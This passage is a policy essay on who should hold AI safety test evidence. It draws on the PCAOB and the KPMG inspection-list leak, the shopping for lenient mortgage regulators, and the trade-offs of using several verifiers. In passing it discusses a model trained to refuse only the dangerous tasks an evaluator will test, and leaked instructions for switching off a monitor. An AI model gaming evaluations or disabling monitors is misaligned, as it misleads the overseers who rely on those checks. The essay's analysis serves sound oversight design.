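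Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had taken nearly the opposite view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought the American government would and should take charge of the most advanced AI, partly because the head of a private company with superhuman AI might be able to overthrow the state. A government at least has courts, a constitution and a chain of command tested over centuries. This is a good argument against leaving everything with the companies, but it is a less persuasive reply to Davidson and his co-authors, because those checks have depended on people who could refuse an illegal order, and AI could make such people unnecessary.

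*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a way to keep that check. Developers would design AI agents to refuse illegal instructions, including those from officials. If this worked, even a president with a million AI agents could not get them to carry out an illegal order. But somebody would have to test whether the agents refused, and the results would be AI safety data. If the executive held the only copy, everyone else would have to take its word that its agents obeyed the law.

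*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence without any plot or sudden seizure of power, as governments and companies come to need their work and taxes less. If so, sharing test results among several institutions might not help much, since the same pressures would act on all of them.

The coup argument also applies more strongly to models than to evidence about them. An agency with a report on a model's hacking skills can't use those skills unless it can also run the model. The main exceptions are findings that someone could exploit directly, such as a hidden password or a way to switch off a monitor. Sole government custody looks most dangerous for these findings, but publishing them would also do the most harm, so it is probably best to share them with a few recipients who do not all answer to the same person.

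### The auditors' regulator

The American regulator of auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), shows how a custodian can be partly private and partly public. Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. Before 2002 the accounting profession largely policed itself. The big firms reviewed one another's quality controls every three years, and no major firm had ever failed a review. Deloitte's favourable review of Arthur Andersen came out in January 2002, a month after Andersen's client Enron went bankrupt.

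A board was supposed to oversee these reviews, but the accounting profession paid for it. In 2000 the accountants' professional association refused to fund special reviews that the SEC had requested, and in January 2002 the board voted to disband. Another huge accounting fraud came to light at the telecommunications company WorldCom that June, and Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act the next month.

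The act created the PCAOB as a nonprofit corporation whose staff are not federal employees. The SEC appoints its five board members and approves its rules and budget, so it controls the PCAOB more tightly than it controls FINRA. At most two members may be certified public accountants. Compulsory fees on public companies and brokers fund the Board, so audit firms can't cut off its money. The Board inspects the largest audit firms every year.

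The Board's rule on secrecy is particularly useful for thinking about AI. The Board keeps inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months, then publishes them if the firm has not fixed the problems to its satisfaction. This gives the firm time to fix the problems and a strong reason to do so. Twelve months would be too long for a frontier developer, which might train and release a model in that time, but a law could use the same rule with a shorter deadline.

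A small accounting firm in Nevada challenged the Board's independence after the Board inspected and criticized it. The SEC could remove Board members only for serious misconduct or failure, and everyone in the case accepted that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that these two protections together left the president with too little control. It struck down the Board members' protection, so the SEC can now remove them at will, and left everything else in place. The majority objected that the public could not trace responsibility for the Board's conduct to anyone it had elected, which is close to the relocation argument. The 2026 ruling on independent agencies probably removes the SEC commissioners' protection as well.

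None of this stopped confidential information from leaking. In the PCAOB's 2014 inspections, KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, received about twice as many adverse comments as its competitors. The next year it hired a PCAOB inspector, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential files with him. Over the following two years, KPMG partners obtained lists of the audits that the Board planned to inspect. Some of the information came from Cynthia Holder, who was about to join KPMG, and some from Jeffrey Wada, who hoped to. KPMG staff then reviewed those audits and improved the files before the inspectors arrived.

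The scheme ended in 2017 when a KPMG partner reported it. The SEC fined the firm $50 million, partly because employees had also cheated on training exams. A jury convicted Wada and a senior KPMG partner of fraud in 2019. An appeals court later undercut those convictions when it held in another case that confidential regulatory information of this kind is not "property" under the fraud statutes.

The leaked information was a list of what the inspectors would examine and contained no client secrets. An AI developer could gain even more from such a list. If it knew which dangerous tasks an evaluator would test, it could train the model to refuse only those, and the evaluator would wrongly report that the model was safe. Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people, so such leaks are a realistic worry whether the evaluator is public or private. A law on AI verifiers could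 make leaking a test plan a specific offence instead of relying on general fraud statutes.

Politicians have been reshaping the PCAOB for years. In 2021 the SEC, under Democratic leadership, dismissed the Board's chairman. In May 2025 the Republican majority in the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the Board and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not qualify for the special budget procedure. In July Erica Williams, the Board's head, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman. Early in 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three new members to the Board and approved a budget about 9% smaller than the previous year's.

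Opponents of the Board said it was expensive and duplicated the SEC. Its defenders replied that the SEC didn't have enough inspectors to replace it. Whichever side was right, this was elected oversight in use, since voters chose a new government and that government changed the regulator. Such changes are a problem for a government custodian because new leaders inherit its files. A developer that shares a dangerous finding with an official it trusts in 2026 cannot know who will be reading it in 2029, and may share less as a result.

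### One custodian or several?

A legislature could require several custodians instead of choosing between a private and a public one. This would remove the monopoly on the evidence and let outsiders compare the custodians' conclusions. Whether it would make anyone safer depends on how the custodians' findings are combined.

Suppose each verifier passes 20% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are independent. If four verifiers must all approve a model, the chance that a dangerous one gets through is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If the developer needs only one approval and can try all four, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

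| Rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 20% | 10% |
| Four verifiers, all must approve | 0.16% | 34% |
| Four verifiers, any one is enough | 59% | 0.01% |

Four verifiers can therefore be far better than one or nearly three times as bad. The unanimous rule also refuses about a third of safe models, and the figures overstate its benefit because real verifiers would not be independent. If all four worked from files that the same developer had selected, they would tend to miss the same problems.

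Companies can also shop among public regulators. Until 2011, American mortgage lenders could choose between federal supervisors that were funded by fees from the institutions they oversaw. Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. The agency also supervised Washington Mutual, which supplied between 12% and 15% of the agency's revenue. In 2008, Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history. Congress later abolished the agency.

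A legislature could prevent most shopping for lenient verifiers by requiring a developer to disclose every verifier it hired, including any it dismissed before a report came out. Assigning verifiers to developers, as researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors, would stop it altogether.

Dividing evidence among custodians is different from duplicating it. The tasks of OpenAI's four assessors, as ITPro describes them, hardly overlap. This prevents any one assessor from knowing everything, but if Transluce missed a serious flaw in OpenAI's alignment tests, the other three would probably be unable to notice it.

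State attorneys general come closer to real duplication. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 of them subpoenaed OpenAI about its business practices and its effects on users (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states demanded more openness from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Both Republicans and Democrats have joined these efforts, so no single party or administration can easily call them off.

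Having several custodians raises the risk of leaks. If each had a 5% chance of leaking in a given year, and the leaks were independent, four custodians would have a 19% chance of at least one leak that year. That risk may be acceptable for a summary of test scores, but it probably isn't for working instructions on how to disable a monitor. A legislature could reasonably give several bodies the conclusions and only two the instructions.

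| Form of custody | Example | Abuse it prevents | Abuse it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | METR; the Frontier Model Forum | A government quietly exploits a dangerous capability or uses test results to put pressure on a developer | The custodian softens or buries findings to please the developers it depends on, and no official can correct it |
| Public | CAISSI; the UK AI Security Institute | A custodian serves its paying clients or member companies | The executive suppresses findings, keeps them for its own use or favours companies it likes |
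| Mixed | The PCAOB | The industry cuts off its regulator's money or chooses its leaders | Each new government installs its own people, and staff can still leak to the firms they inspect |
| Plural | State attorneys general; several licensed verifiers | One body monopolizes the evidence or hides its own mistakes | Developers shop for a lenient verifier, and secrets leak from whichever body guards them least well |
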